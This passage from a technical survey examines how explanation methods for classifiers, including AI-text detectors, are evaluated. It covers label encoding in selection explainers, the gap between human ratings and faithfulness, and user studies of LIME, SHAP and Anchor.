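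Suppose an explanation method is given the true label and shows the one feature that best supports it. For a machine-written text with only word A, it shows that A is present, which by itself makes machine authorship 80% probable. For a human-written text with only word A, it shows that B is absent, which by itself makes human authorship 80% probable. A reader who guesses from the feature shown is right about all the conflicting texts. Accuracy over the whole collection rises from 80% to 96%, although the reader sees less of each text than the classifier does.

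EVAL-X would also report 96%, because its predictor would make the same predictions from A's presence and B's absence. Hiding the true labels from the explanation method fixes this. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath proved that selections made without the label cannot, on average, predict it better than the full input does.

Using the predicted class instead of the true one prevents this inflation of average scores, but an explanation of a single case can still be misleading. In one of the paper's examples, a patient has a 55% probability of returning to hospital, and the discharge note includes the phrase "denies chest pain". An explanation that leaves out "denies" could make the probability appear to be 80%.

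*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) deliberately used one-sided selection to obtain high EVAL-X scores. For each film review, the procedure picked words by how much more likely they were under the predicted label, using the classifier only to get that label. This is close to what DFAX computes, which also favours values typical of the predicted class. Ten words per review gave an EVAL-X accuracy of 83.7%, above the cutoff for detecting encoding. These words carry evidence about sentiment, unlike a code made of pixel positions, but the result confirms that a procedure can get a high EVAL-X score without access to how the classifier reached its prediction.

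*Don't be fooled* recommends methods that take all the classes into account. These prefer a set of features $S$ for which the class probabilities stay close to those for the full input. One measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\sum_y p(y\mid x)\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x_S)},$$

which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. REAL-X meets this description, and the paper adds two methods that do, SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL.

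In the two-word example, showing only A for a conflicting text moves the probability of machine authorship from 50% to 80%, which the divergence penalises. Showing both words brings it back to 50%, but so does showing neither, because half of all texts are machine-written. Matching the probabilities prevents an explanation from suggesting more certainty than the full text supports, but does not by itself ensure that the reader sees the conflict.

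### A general definition of encoding

For several years, researchers knew encoding mainly from examples. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define it through conditional dependence. An explanation encodes if the label still depends on which features the explanation selected once the values of those features are known. Roughly, in symbols,

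$$p(y\mid x_S,\;S\text{ was selected})\neq p(y\mid x_S).$$

A jointly trained predictor learns the left-hand side, but the values of the selected features justify only the right-hand side. *Explaining by Removing* had already noted that the original justification for L2X, which is based on the information that the selected features share with the output, holds only if the predictor's output equals the right-hand side.

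The definition covers the earlier cases. A white pixel near the middle of an image is compatible with several digits, but if L2X selects that pixel only for a 3, the selection identifies the digit. Similarly, if the selector keeps heart images only when troponin is abnormal, their selection reveals the abnormal troponin in addition to what the images show. The two-word example also counts as encoding. Of the texts that contain A, 80% are machine-written, but of the texts for which the method shows A's presence, 96% are (if it selects at random when both features support the label).

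Encoding therefore does not come only from joint training. Puli and colleagues report that, in the task they studied, a language model's explanations also showed encoding.

An explanation can be unfaithful even if it does not encode. Suppose a detector uses only A, but the selector picks B in every text. The explanation is unfaithful, but it does not encode, because the choice of B gives no information beyond B's value.

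### Networks that imitate Shapley values

FastSHAP scores every feature instead of selecting some. It estimates an input's Shapley values in one pass, without sampling new subsets of features for each input. No predictor is trained on its scores, so the explainer and a predictor cannot learn to encode the label in them. However, FastSHAP explains one class at a time, and *Don't be fooled* lists it among the methods whose top features can leak the label. A variant, FastSHAP-KL, considers all the classes.

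A network trained to approximate Shapley values can also get them wrong. *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) gives the example of a restaurant review that a language model classified as negative. The Shapley values gave weight to the words "not amazing". The explainer network missed those words and mishandled "Better than", which came from a comparison with chain pizza.

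They deal with this by predicting which inputs will get a poor explanation. One way is to train several copies of the explainer from different random starting points and measure how much their scores differ for a given input. Another is to train a further network to estimate the explainer's error. Inputs with low uncertainty keep the fast explanation. For the rest, the method computes a rough Shapley estimate by sampling and combines it with the fast one, using weights chosen beforehand to minimize the error. In the restaurant review, the mean squared error fell from 0.31 to 0.07.

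The user decides what share of inputs gets the slower treatment, which matters because sampling takes a lot of computation. An estimate from 12 random orders requires 12 runs of the classifier for each feature and one additional run overall, or 2,401 runs for a text of 200 tokens.

Disagreement between copies is a reasonable warning sign, but agreement is weaker evidence, since copies with the same design and training data may share a mistake. The training data for the error-predicting network are also rough estimates, because exact Shapley values would take too much computation. *Selective Explanations* can bring a fast explanation closer to the Shapley values, which it uses as its standard throughout, but if those values give weight to a word that the classifier ignores, a perfect imitation will too.

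### Training explainers on tests of faithfulness

*Hide&Seek* (2026) identifies information leakage and slow training as problems with earlier methods. Like L2X, it learns selection and prediction jointly under a single objective. Joint training allowed the predictor in L2X to learn a code, so a method built this way needs some other safeguard against that.

Other recent methods train an explainer directly on measures of faithfulness. Møller and colleagues use deletion and insertion scores, and Shanklin and colleagues describe DeepFaith as bringing ten measures into a common framework for training an explainer. A fixed classifier cannot learn to read a code in the explainer's selections, but it may respond to masked inputs in ways that have little to do with normal use, and training could find selections that exploit those responses.

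Two common measures, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, can also conflict. Shanklin and colleagues prove that they sometimes rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Sufficiency measures how well the selected features alone preserve the classifier's output, and comprehensiveness measures how much the output drops when those features are removed. Suppose a detector flags any text that contains the word A or the word B, and an essay contains both. A selector penalized for each feature it keeps will keep only one word, say A. That selection is perfectly sufficient, because A alone triggers the flag, but its comprehensiveness is zero, because B still triggers the flag when A is removed.

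Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice between such measures must be justified by the setting in which people will use the explanation. An explanation that names only A is enough for a teacher who wants to know what was sufficient to flag the essay, but a student who deletes A because of it will find the essay still flagged.

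## What expert and lay ratings of explanations measure

Jacovi and Goldberg object that human ratings of an explanation measure its plausibility, not its faithfulness. How much we can still learn from a rating depends on what the raters are asked and what they compare the explanation with.

### Two radiologists and fifty chest X-rays

Jethani and colleagues asked two radiologists to compare the selections of REAL-X with those of three jointly trained methods, L2X, INVASE and BASE-X. All four were trained on X-rays labelled as normal or as showing an enlarged heart. Doctors diagnose an enlarged heart by comparing its greatest width with that of the chest cavity and examining its outline, so a useful selection should include the edges of both the heart and the chest cavity. For each of 50 randomly chosen X-rays, the radiologists saw the four selections in random order and ranked them by whether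 they contained enough information for the diagnosis.

The average ranks were 1.08 for REAL-X, 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X, so REAL-X came first or tied for first on almost every X-ray.

The radiologists' ranking is a reasonable check for encoding. A radiologist has not trained alongside the selector and cannot read a code in its choice of regions, so an encoded selection looks useless to her. The radiologists also distinguished between three methods with similar EVAL-X accuracy. That accuracy was 54.0% for L2X, 52.3% for INVASE and 51.7% for BASE-X, all close to chance and in the reverse of the radiologists' order. Perhaps the radiologists gave credit for parts of the heart's outline that were too incomplete to help EVAL-X's predictor.

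The ranking cannot show whether a given classifier used the selected regions, because the four methods learned from the true labels. Suppose a hospital's classifier recognises enlarged hearts by traces left by the portable scanner that staff use for very sick patients. A faithful explanation would highlight those traces, and radiologists would rank it last. They might give the top rank to an outline of the heart drawn without running the classifier.

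### A vote on animal photographs

The radiologists had a medical criterion to apply, but many surveys only ask people which explanation they prefer. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes one such survey, which Zofia Frackowiak carried out for a master's thesis using photographs of ten familiar animals and three explanation methods.

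ProtoPNet compares parts of a photograph with typical parts, such as a patch of stripes, that it learned from training images, and classifies the photograph by these similarities. ACE cuts photographs into patches, groups similar patches into concepts, and measures how strongly each concept affects the network's score for an animal. RISE, which comes from the same paper as the deletion and insertion scores, runs the network on many randomly masked copies of a photograph and gives high scores to pixels that tend to be visible when the network's confidence is high.

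For each photograph, respondents saw up to six maps from different runs of these methods, without the methods' names, and chose at most two as the best. Differences in graphical style had confused people in a pilot study, so Frackowiak redrew all the maps in one style. In 148 completed surveys, ProtoPNet received 1,045 points, ACE 763 and RISE 643. ProtoPNet's lead was largest for the zebra, panda and tiger, while ACE scored highest for the bison and almost tied for the elephant.

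Respondents could see what each map highlighted, but they had no information about how the network behaved when those parts of the photograph changed. They could only compare the map with their own idea of the animal, and they seem to have done so. Respondents also said which features matter most for recognising each animal, and their answers correlated strongly with the votes. Support for ProtoPNet correlated with expecting stripes on a tiger or zebra, and support for ACE with expecting an elephant's trunk. A map that highlighted a zebra's stripes could therefore win the vote even if the network relied on the grass behind the zebra.

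Respondents with experience of explanation methods preferred ProtoPNet, and those without it preferred ACE. A map's faithfulness does not depend on who is looking at it, so the votes must partly reflect differences between the respondents. ProtoPNet in its usual form is itself a classifier, so its maps may describe a different network from the one that ACE and RISE explain, and the vote does not account for this difference.

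Stefanowski concludes that simple satisfaction questionnaires are inadequate, and recommends pilot studies and additional questions like the one about animal features.

### Words that look wrong

The animal survey did not establish what the network used, so no one could tell whether the winning maps were correct. In *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) used classifiers simple enough that explanations of them could be checked for correctness. For each of five Amazon product categories, they trained a logistic regression to tell one-star from five-star reviews by their words.

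Some of the most influential words appear to indicate the wrong sentiment. In reviews of car products, "fit" indicates a negative review, because buyers take a good fit for granted and mention it mostly when a part does not fit. "Problems" can indicate a positive review because of phrases such as "without any problems". "Minutes" is positive for car products, where reviews describe installation in five minutes, and negative for pet products, where they describe products breaking within minutes.

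Qu and colleagues took words with very high or very low coefficients and used a language model to find those likely to puzzle people. They kept only words whose removal made the classifier significantly worse, so the classifier almost certainly relied on them. Each of 300 crowdworkers then saw four of these words and judged whether each one suggested a positive or a negative review, and whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence of that sentiment. The correct answer to the second question was always yes.

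Fifty of the crowdworkers had only their intuition. They chose the right sentiment half the time, and they also accepted the word as strong evidence in only a quarter of all cases. Guessing on both questions would give the same result. They did not see the classifier's answers until the end, so strictly speaking they were not rating an explanation. But someone who does not regard "fit" as a sign of a bad review would probably give a low rating to an explanation that names it, even though the explanation is true of the classifier. The researchers chose the words because they were puzzling, so the one-quarter figure does not show how often this happens with ordinary explanations.

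Of the other participants, one group also saw a pie chart of how many training reviews containing the word were positive and how many were negative. This group gave more correct answers to both questions, but was not significantly better at describing how reviewers use the word, and did not find the system more understandable or trustworthy. Another group saw the chart and common phrases containing the word, and scored higher on all these measures.

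The classifiers used the words in the same way whatever the participants saw. Only the participants' knowledge of the reviews differed, and their acceptance of the words changed with that knowledge. The additional information also explained the data more than it explained the classifier. It showed why "fit" predicts a bad review, but the classifier does not use that reason in its calculation.

People can also accept false explanations. Qu and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers highlighted random words in reviews as predictive, and participants made up reasons why those words mattered.

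### Agreement with evidence that people marked

Collecting new ratings for every explanation is slow. Many researchers instead ask annotators once to mark the words that justify each label, and then compute how well an explanation matches the marks. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven text datasets with such marks. One of their measures, token F1, combines precision $P$, the share of highlighted words that annotators marked, with recall $R$, the share of marked words that the explanation highlighted:

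$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

If an explanation highlights five words, annotators mark four, and three words are in both sets, precision is 0.6, recall is 0.75 and the F1 score is 0.67.

DeYoung and colleagues warn that agreement with annotators does not show whether the model relied on the words they marked, so they measure faithfulness separately, by comprehensiveness and sufficiency. What annotators mark also depends on their instructions. In e-SNLI, one of the seven datasets, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When the answer was "neither", annotators could mark words only in the second sentence. A faithful explanation that included a word from the first sentence would therefore score lower on agreement.

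*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) presents a dataset of 20,148 posts from the social media sites Twitter and Gab. Crowdworkers labelled each post hateful, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words that justified a hateful or offensive label. Mathew and colleagues trained two networks, each with and without a penalty for attention weights that differed from the highlighting. Attention weights determine how much each word contributes when a network combines the words of a text, and researchers often use them as an explanation.

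The table gives each score without and with the penalty. BiRNN is a network that reads a text in both directions, and BERT is a pre-trained language network. Sufficiency here is a drop in probability, so lower is better.

| Network and explanation | Token F1 (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiRNN, attention | 0.369 → 0.506 | 0.278 → 0.281 | 0.001 → 0.039 |
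| BiRNN, LIME | 0.386 → 0.407 | 0.308 → 0.343 | −0.075 → −0.075 |
| BERT, attention | 0.497 → 0.411 | 0.447 → 0.424 | 0.057 → 0.160 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.468 → 0.452 | 0.436 → 0.500 | 0.008 → 0.004 |

For the BiRNN's attention weights, agreement with people rose considerably, but comprehensiveness hardly changed and sufficiency worsened. For LIME's explanations of BERT, agreement fell slightly while both measures of faithfulness improved. Someone who chose between the two versions of either network by agreement alone could choose the one with less faithful explanations.

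More recent results are mixed. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, trained networks on the same posts with several ways of representing the marks. The version with the highest token F1 among their best (0.681) had a comprehensiveness of 0.406, while another had a higher comprehensiveness (0.479) but a token F1 of only 0.504. On a dataset of Portuguese Instagram comments, however, one version led on token F1, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They used a single random seed, so small differences between versions may not be repeatable.

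Muscato and colleagues also question whether there is one human answer to match. The annotators' marks had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 for HateXplain and 0.62 for the Portuguese comments, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more agreement than chance would produce. Researchers usually keep only the words that a majority marked, which hides the disagreement and means that an explanation could match one annotator exactly and still receive a poor score.

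The labels that the marked words are meant to justify are also uncertain. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), a classifier disagreed with HateXplain's label on 597 of 1,922 test posts, and two researchers who reviewed these posts found 335 problematic cases. They reviewed only the disagreements, so this is not an error rate for the whole dataset. If a label is wrong, the words that annotators marked to justify it are a poor standard for judging explanations. *X-MuTeST* (2026) adds new word-level marks for hate speech in Hindi, Telugu and English.

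Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested directly whether explanations that match human marks are also more faithful. For each language model, they took about 400 texts from e-SNLI and kept the 20% of words that an explanation scored highest. They counted how often these words preserved the model's prediction better than random sets of the same size. The correlation between this success rate and the overlap with human marks was smaller than 0.04 for every model.

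With 400 texts, the test could easily have missed a correlation below about 0.14. The measure of faithfulness is also unstable. For one model's attention weights, the top words beat random ones 86.4% of the time when Basu and Chakraborty deleted the other words, but 42.6% of the time when they replaced those words with words from other texts. An unstable measure can hide a real correlation, so the result is better evidence against a strong correlation than against a weak one.

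### The four combinations

Human agreement and faithfulness can occur together, separately or not at all:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **People agree** | The classifier relies on "great" in a positive review, and the explanation names "great". | The classifier relies on a coloured square in the corner of a picture, and the explanation highlights the shirt in the middle. |
| **People disagree** | The classifier relies on "fit" in a negative review, and the explanation names "fit". | The classifier relies on "gorgeous" in a positive review, and the explanation names "a". |

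A high rating shows that people find an explanation plausible, but not whether it accurately describes the classifier. A low rating may come from a true explanation of a strange classifier or from a bad explanation of a sensible one. Basu and Chakraborty found gradient explanations that highlighted "a" instead of words like "gorgeous". In the four such cases they examined, the highlighted words never preserved the prediction better than random ones.

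The example of the coloured square comes from *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* by Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026). They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds, and in some versions added a square whose colour usually indicated the type of garment. They had no human raters, so they used the garment's exact outline as the evidence a person would expect. They then trained networks with a penalty for explanations that differed from that outline.

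The penalties increased the share of the explanation inside the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average. Accuracy on pictures whose added clue no longer matched the garment rose by at most 1.6 points, so the networks had changed much less than their explanations. Training on pictures of the garment alone, which changes the evidence instead of the explanation, raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

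The penalties acted on a gradient explanation, and the explanations also improved mainly for gradient methods. LIME, SHAP and a method that covers parts of the picture improved less, although they explained the same networks. If the networks had switched to using the garment, these methods should have shown it too. Before the additional training, an explanation that pointed at the square could be highly faithful, because the network was using the square.

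Explanations that people reject can be the most important ones to see. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) replaced words for one race, gender or religion with words for another and measured how much hate-speech classifiers changed their predictions. The best explanation methods tended to give these words larger scores where the predictions changed more. Few people would accept the mention of a religion as evidence of hate speech, so a developer who kept only explanations that people approved of might discard the ones that reveal the bias. But Wang and colleagues also found that explanations were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models.

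The words that annotators mark would not reliably reveal such a bias either. "White" is among the three content words that HateXplain's annotators highlighted most often in offensive posts. An explanation that names "white" may therefore match the annotators' highlights on one post and expose a classifier's mistake on another.

### When agreement is informative

Agreement is a sensible test when the aim is to learn about the task. A medical student who wants to know what an enlarged heart looks like isn't interested in any particular classifier, and the radiologists' ranking is good evidence that REAL-X's selections would help her. Even then, a low rating does not prove that an explanation is wrong, because a method that finds only what experts already know will get better ratings than one that also finds something new. For example, the word "fit" does predict bad reviews of car products,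 although many people do not expect it to.

Agreement can also say something about a classifier if there is separate evidence that the classifier uses what people use. Dembinsky and colleagues obtained such evidence by testing their networks on pictures that showed only the garment and on pictures that showed only the added clue. They subtracted one accuracy from the other:

$$\Phi=A_{\text{garment}}-A_{\text{clue}}.$$

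A large positive value means that the network can classify from the garment but not from the clue. Networks trained on pictures without an added clue had such values. For these networks, an explanation that highlights the garment is more likely to be right than one that highlights the background. The test does not show which part of the garment matters, so a person's preference for an explanation that highlights the sleeve over one that highlights the collar would still not be evidence about the network.

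The difference in accuracy is also measured over a whole set of pictures, and a network may rely on different evidence in some of them. Suppose a network uses the garment in 90 of 100 pictures and the coloured square in the other ten. A method that always highlights the garment would satisfy the raters every time, but it would be wrong about the ten pictures an auditor most needs to find.

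## Whether explanations help people predict a detector

In a forward simulation, people study a classifier's answers together with explanations, then predict its answers to new inputs. The experimenter compares their predictions with the classifier's actual answers, so a false explanation gains nothing from being convincing. An explanation that always highlights the garment would do worse in this test than it does with raters, because participants would predict wrongly wherever the network relies on the coloured square.

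When participants predict a classifier's output for an input, they should not see an explanation of that input. An explanation that merely encoded the output would let them predict perfectly without learning how the classifier works, as Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) point out in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*.

### Three explanation methods and three text detectors

Schoenegger and colleagues ran a forward simulation on AI-text detectors with LIME, SHAP and Anchor. Anchor explains an answer with a rule, which is a set of words. As long as those words stay in the text, changing other words should leave the answer the same with at least a chosen probability (75% in this study). All three methods run the detector on altered copies of a text. None is data-driven, but the test would also work for data-driven methods, because it needs only texts, the detector's answers and explanations.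 With a stored record of answers, an experimenter could show people explanations for half of the texts and ask them to predict the detector's answers on the rest, even if the detector's owner allowed no queries.

However, such a test would have the same limits as the record. If two words always occur together, people who learn the wrong one will still predict every answer correctly.

The study used 305 short texts on finance, medicine and computer science, some by people and some by ChatGPT. Two of the detectors were RoBERTa networks. One had trained on texts of this kind and was right about 99% of them, while the other had trained on web pages and the output of GPT-2, an older language model, and was right about 92%. The third, DetectGPT, was right about 74%. It makes small rewrites $z$ of a text $x$ and computes

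$$d(x)=\log p(x)-\mathbb{E}_z[\log p(z)],$$

where $p$ is the probability that a language model gives a text. Schoenegger (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, explains that rewriting tends to lower the probability of machine-written text more, so a high value of $d$ suggests a machine. To save computation, the study ran a reduced version with five rewrites per text instead of 100.

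Schoenegger and colleagues first measured faithfulness without human participants. In the pointing game, they mixed sentences from human and machine-written texts. If a detector called the mixture machine-written, the word with the highest score in the explanation should have come from a machine-written sentence. This assumes the detector responds to the sentences that match its answer, which is more reasonable for the two accurate detectors than for DetectGPT. In the second test, they masked the ten most important words according to the explanation and measured how far the detector's accuracy fell on texts it had originally classified correctly.

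They also measured stability in three ways. First, they explained the same text five times. Second, they replaced a single word without changing the detector's answer. The explanations should agree in both tests. Third, they rewrote the end of a text until the answer changed. The explanation should then give the new ending higher scores than the old ending or the unchanged beginning.

| | SHAP | LIME | Anchor | Random scores |
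|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game, share correct | 0.692 | 0.546 | 0.589 | 0.565 |
| Fall in accuracy after masking ten words | 50.4% | 46.9% | 28.3% | 51.2% |
| Agreement between repeated runs | 0.695 | 0.136 | 0.160 | −0.167 |
| Agreement after replacing one word | 0.596 | 0.394 | 0.210 | −0.139 |
| New ending scores above old ending | 0.799 | 0.598 | 0.512 | 0.486 |
| New ending scores above beginning | 0.774 | 0.587 | 0.289 | 0.498 |

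The agreement row reports Krippendorff's alpha, so LIME's 0.136 means that a user who asked for the same explanation twice could get quite different words. SHAP scores higher partly because the version in this study is deterministic when the detector is.

The masking test is weak evidence about any of the methods, because masking ten random words affected the detectors as much as masking the ten that SHAP ranked highest. Schoenegger suggests that some detectors may respond to a text's coherence, which masking words anywhere would reduce. SHAP's results in the pointing game and the rewritten endings are better evidence that it found what the detectors responded to.

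### The method that users preferred

The user study had 36 participants, all students with a background in computer science, 27 of whom had never worked with explanation methods. Each saw one method's explanations of one detector. They first looked at 18 texts with the detector's answers, then predicted its answers for 18 other texts. They then saw the first 18 again with explanations and predicted the answers for the second 18 again. Schoenegger and colleagues told participants to predict the detector's answers rather than judge who wrote the texts. The researchers had paired texts with similar explanations, so that what participants learned from one text might apply to the other.

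Participants also rated every explanation from 1 to 5 on whether it helped them understand why the detector gave its answer, understand how the detector works, and predict what it would do.

| | Correct before | Correct after | p-value | Why | How | Predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 74.1% | 64.4% | 0.006 | 3.60 | 3.37 | 3.31 |
| SHAP | 75.5% | 77.8% | 0.551 | 3.06 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| Anchor | 69.4% | 69.9% | 1.000 | 2.57 | 2.48 | 2.51 |

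The percentages are based on 216 predictions per method. After seeing the explanations, the LIME group got 21 fewer predictions right, the SHAP group five more and the Anchor group one more. Users rated LIME highest on all three questions, including whether it would help them predict, although it made their predictions less accurate and the other methods had no clear effect.

The contrast is sharper for single detectors. People who saw LIME's explanations of the detector trained on GPT-2 output gave the highest ratings in the study, averaging 4.00 for understanding why, but their accuracy fell from 68.1% to 56.9%. For the same detector, LIME's top word came from a matching sentence in only 40.2% of the mixed texts, compared with 48.4% for random scores. These participants seem to have learned something false from the explanations while finding them helpful.

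Only twelve people tested each method, though. The significance test treats all predictions as independent, but each person made 18, so the p-value of 0.006 is probably too low. The study also had no group that predicted twice without seeing explanations in between, and Schoenegger and colleagues accept that they cannot fully separate the effect of the explanations from growing familiarity with the texts. But familiarity should have helped the LIME group as much as the others, and that group's accuracy fell with all three detectors.

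LIME showed ten words per text, while SHAP scored every word. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that this difference in length matters. A short list is easier to read, but it is also easier to mistake for a rule. They advise against showing these explanations to untrained users of such detectors, but consider SHAP useful for people who want to explore a model or a dataset.

### Huskies, leaves and foxes

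In the text study, everyone predicted first without explanations and then with them. Colin and colleagues criticise that order in earlier work because people may improve through practice alone. In their own experiments on images, each participant saw only one kind of explanation or none. They recruited 1,150 people online and kept about 240 for each of three tasks. Participants studied five pictures with the network's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new ones without explanations, and they did this three times. The usefulness of a method is the ratio

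$$\text{Utility}=\frac{P(\text{correct prediction after training with explanations})}{P(\text{correct prediction after training without them})},$$

combined over the three rounds. A value above 1 means that the explanations helped. One control group saw maps of eye-catching regions, computed without the network, in case any highlighting made people pay more attention. Their utility was 0.95, 1.02 and 0.94 on the three tasks.

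The first network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the last round, people correctly predicted 62.9% of its answers without explanations and 84.1% with Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's overall utility was 1.34. Two other methods also helped significantly.

The second task used leaves from two plant families that non-botanists can hardly tell apart. Plain saliency maps, which had not helped significantly with the huskies, were among the best methods here, with a utility of 1.13. On the third task, a widely used network often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and none of the six methods helped, including Grad-CAM, which had a utility of 0.90.

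Existing measures of explanation quality did not predict these differences. Colin and colleagues cite earlier research in which agreement with human annotations did not correlate with how much explanations helped people make decisions. In their own data, the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful on the two tasks where explanations helped at all. Six methods on a few tasks are limited evidence for a general rule, and the deletion score is itself a flawed measure of faithfulness. A faithful map can also fail to help people because they cannot work out what it means.

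Colin and colleagues think this happened with the foxes. A map shows which parts of an image affect the network's output, but not which features of those parts matter. If it highlights the ears of both species, a participant still does not know which ear shape means "kit fox". To test this idea, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that explanations tended to be less useful when the regions were more similar. Highlighted text probably has the same problem. Highlighting "crucial" does not show whether the detector responds to the word itself, to how predictable it is in that sentence or to its third appearance on the page.

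For the huskies and the foxes, Colin and colleagues chose pictures so that the network was wrong about half of them, which meant that recognising the animals didn't help participants predict the network's answers. Schoenegger and colleagues balanced their texts by which answer the detector gave, but not by whether that answer was correct. Since one of their detectors was right 99% of the time, a participant who could recognise machine writing could have predicted its answers almost perfectly without understanding how it worked.

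### What experts notice in machine-written text

Some people can tell articles written by language models from articles written by humans. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, gave 300 non-fiction articles to five people who often used language models for writing. Journalists wrote half of the articles, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro, which newer models have since replaced, wrote the rest. The five people had no training for the task and got no feedback on their answers, but their majority vote was wrong about only one article. Four people who rarely or never used language models for writing did about as well as guessing on a set of 60 articles, although they were confident.

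The five experts also explained each judgement. Vocabulary came up in 53.1% of their explanations, sentence structure in 35.9%, grammar and punctuation in 24.8%, originality in 23.7% and quotations in 22.3%. The experts mentioned words such as "testament" and "crucial", lists of exactly three items, and quoted speakers who all sound alike.

A teacher might want to use such a list to explain why a checker flagged an essay. Creo and Ranganath trained their detector on annotations of this kind, but most detectors learn from labels alone or, like DetectGPT, calculate probabilities. DetectGPT has no separate test for whether quotations sound alike, so that similarity can affect its result only through the probabilities of the text and its rewrites.

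Two judges can agree on nearly every article and still use different evidence, like the detectors that respond to word A and word B. A commercial detector, Pangram, caught 99.3% of the machine-written articles in its best setting, the same share as the experts' majority vote, and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the human-written ones. This accuracy doesn't show that it uses the same cues as the experts. The experts also differed from one another in the cues they used. One noticed that GPT-4o and Claude kept naming people Emily or Sarah, another concentrated on the flow of an article, and a third on whether quotations sounded natural.

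The experts' cues give the wrong prediction when a detector makes mistakes that the experts do not. Russell and colleagues asked the experts to list their cues, compiled the lists into a guidebook, and told o1-pro to write 30 articles that avoided those cues. The experts' majority vote still identified all 30 as AI-written, but Binoculars, an open-source detector, identified only two. Someone who used the experts' judgements to predict Binoculars would have been wrong about the other 28.

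Russell and colleagues also gave the guidebook to GPT-4o and asked it to find machine-written articles. It identified one of the same 30, or 3.3%. Perhaps GPT-4o applied the guidebook badly, or perhaps the experts' explanations of their own reasoning were incomplete, so that the guidebook does not fully describe how they judge articles.

### Paragraph breaks as evidence of authorship

A detector can also rely on cues that no expert would list. Pudasaini and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier on each of their two collections. PAN CLEF has 23,707 training texts, mainly essays, news and fiction, and COLING has 610,767 from a wider range of sources. The XGBoost classifier trained on PAN CLEF reached an F1 score of 96.9 out of 100 for finding machine-written texts in that collection, but 67.2 on COLING. The other three classifiers fell from above 95 to between 74.9 and 76.6.

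Classifiers trained on COLING showed no such fall. They scored 78.1 to 82.8 on PAN CLEF, about as high as on COLING itself. Pudasaini and colleagues suggest that COLING's variety may produce more robust detectors, or that COLING is harder. But the F1 score makes these detectors look better than they are. Of the 10,000 COLING test texts that the researchers examined most closely, 62.8% were machine-written, so a detector that flagged every text would have scored 77. The best COLING classifier scored about 80 and wrongly flagged 74% of the human texts (2,753 of 3,720).

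According to SHAP, paragraph count had the most influence on this classifier, followed by how far a compression program can shrink the text. The machine-written texts it caught had a median of one paragraph, as did the human texts it wrongly flagged. The human texts it correctly cleared had a median of 17. A person who knew this could predict many of the classifier's answers from the layout alone. The classifier could also flag a pupil's essay because an online form had removed the line breaks.

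The most influential feature for PAN CLEF was the diversity of parts of speech. Pudasaini and colleagues conclude that each detector had learned traits of its own collection instead of traits of machine-written text. A difference in SHAP rankings is weak evidence for this by itself, because features can carry overlapping information. The fall in accuracy and the paragraph counts are stronger evidence.

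Some of the fall across collections may also come from how the measurements were calculated and not from the writing. Pudasaini and colleagues define part-of-speech diversity as the entropy of a text's grammatical tags, which measures how evenly the text uses them. It averages 2.3 for human texts in PAN CLEF and 12.0 in COLING, but an entropy of 12 bits would require about 4,000 different tags, and English taggers use a few dozen. The measure may therefore have been calculated differently for the two collections.

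The detectors also differed in which newer models' texts they missed most often. The best one trained on PAN CLEF missed 23.3% of texts by GPT-5.2 but fewer than 1% of those by DeepSeek V3.2 or Gemini 3 Pro. The best one trained on COLING missed 3.4% of the GPT-5.2 texts and 18.4% of the Gemini texts. A person who had learned to predict either detector on older texts would have to check whether their predictions were still accurate on newer ones.

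### Predicting the detector and deciding better

A student who wants to avoid a false flag needs to predict the checker's answer. A teacher deciding whether the student wrote the essay already has that answer, so predicting it does not directly help her. An explanation helps her only if she can learn from it when to doubt the answer, for instance when an essay has lost its paragraph breaks.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, judge explanations by how much they improve decisions of this kind. Their framework starts with an ideal decision-maker who knows how all the available evidence relates to the truth. With evidence $V$, she can expect to achieve

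$$R_V=\mathbb{E}_{v}\Bigl[\max_a \mathbb{E}_{s}\bigl[u(a,s)\mid V=v\bigr]\Bigr],$$

where $s$ is the truth, such as who wrote the essay, $a$ is her decision and $u$ is the value of that decision given the truth. For each piece of evidence, she picks the decision with the highest expected value.

An explanation $Z$ is calculated from the input $X$ and the classifier's answer $\hat Y$, so it contains nothing that the ideal decision-maker could not work out from those two:

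$$R_{X,\hat Y,Z}=R_{X,\hat Y}.$$

Explanations can therefore help only people who do not already make full use of the text. Before running a study, researchers can estimate how well an ideal decision-maker would do with the text, and how much of the text's useful information people's unaided decisions already contain. If little is left to gain, no explanation will improve the decisions much.

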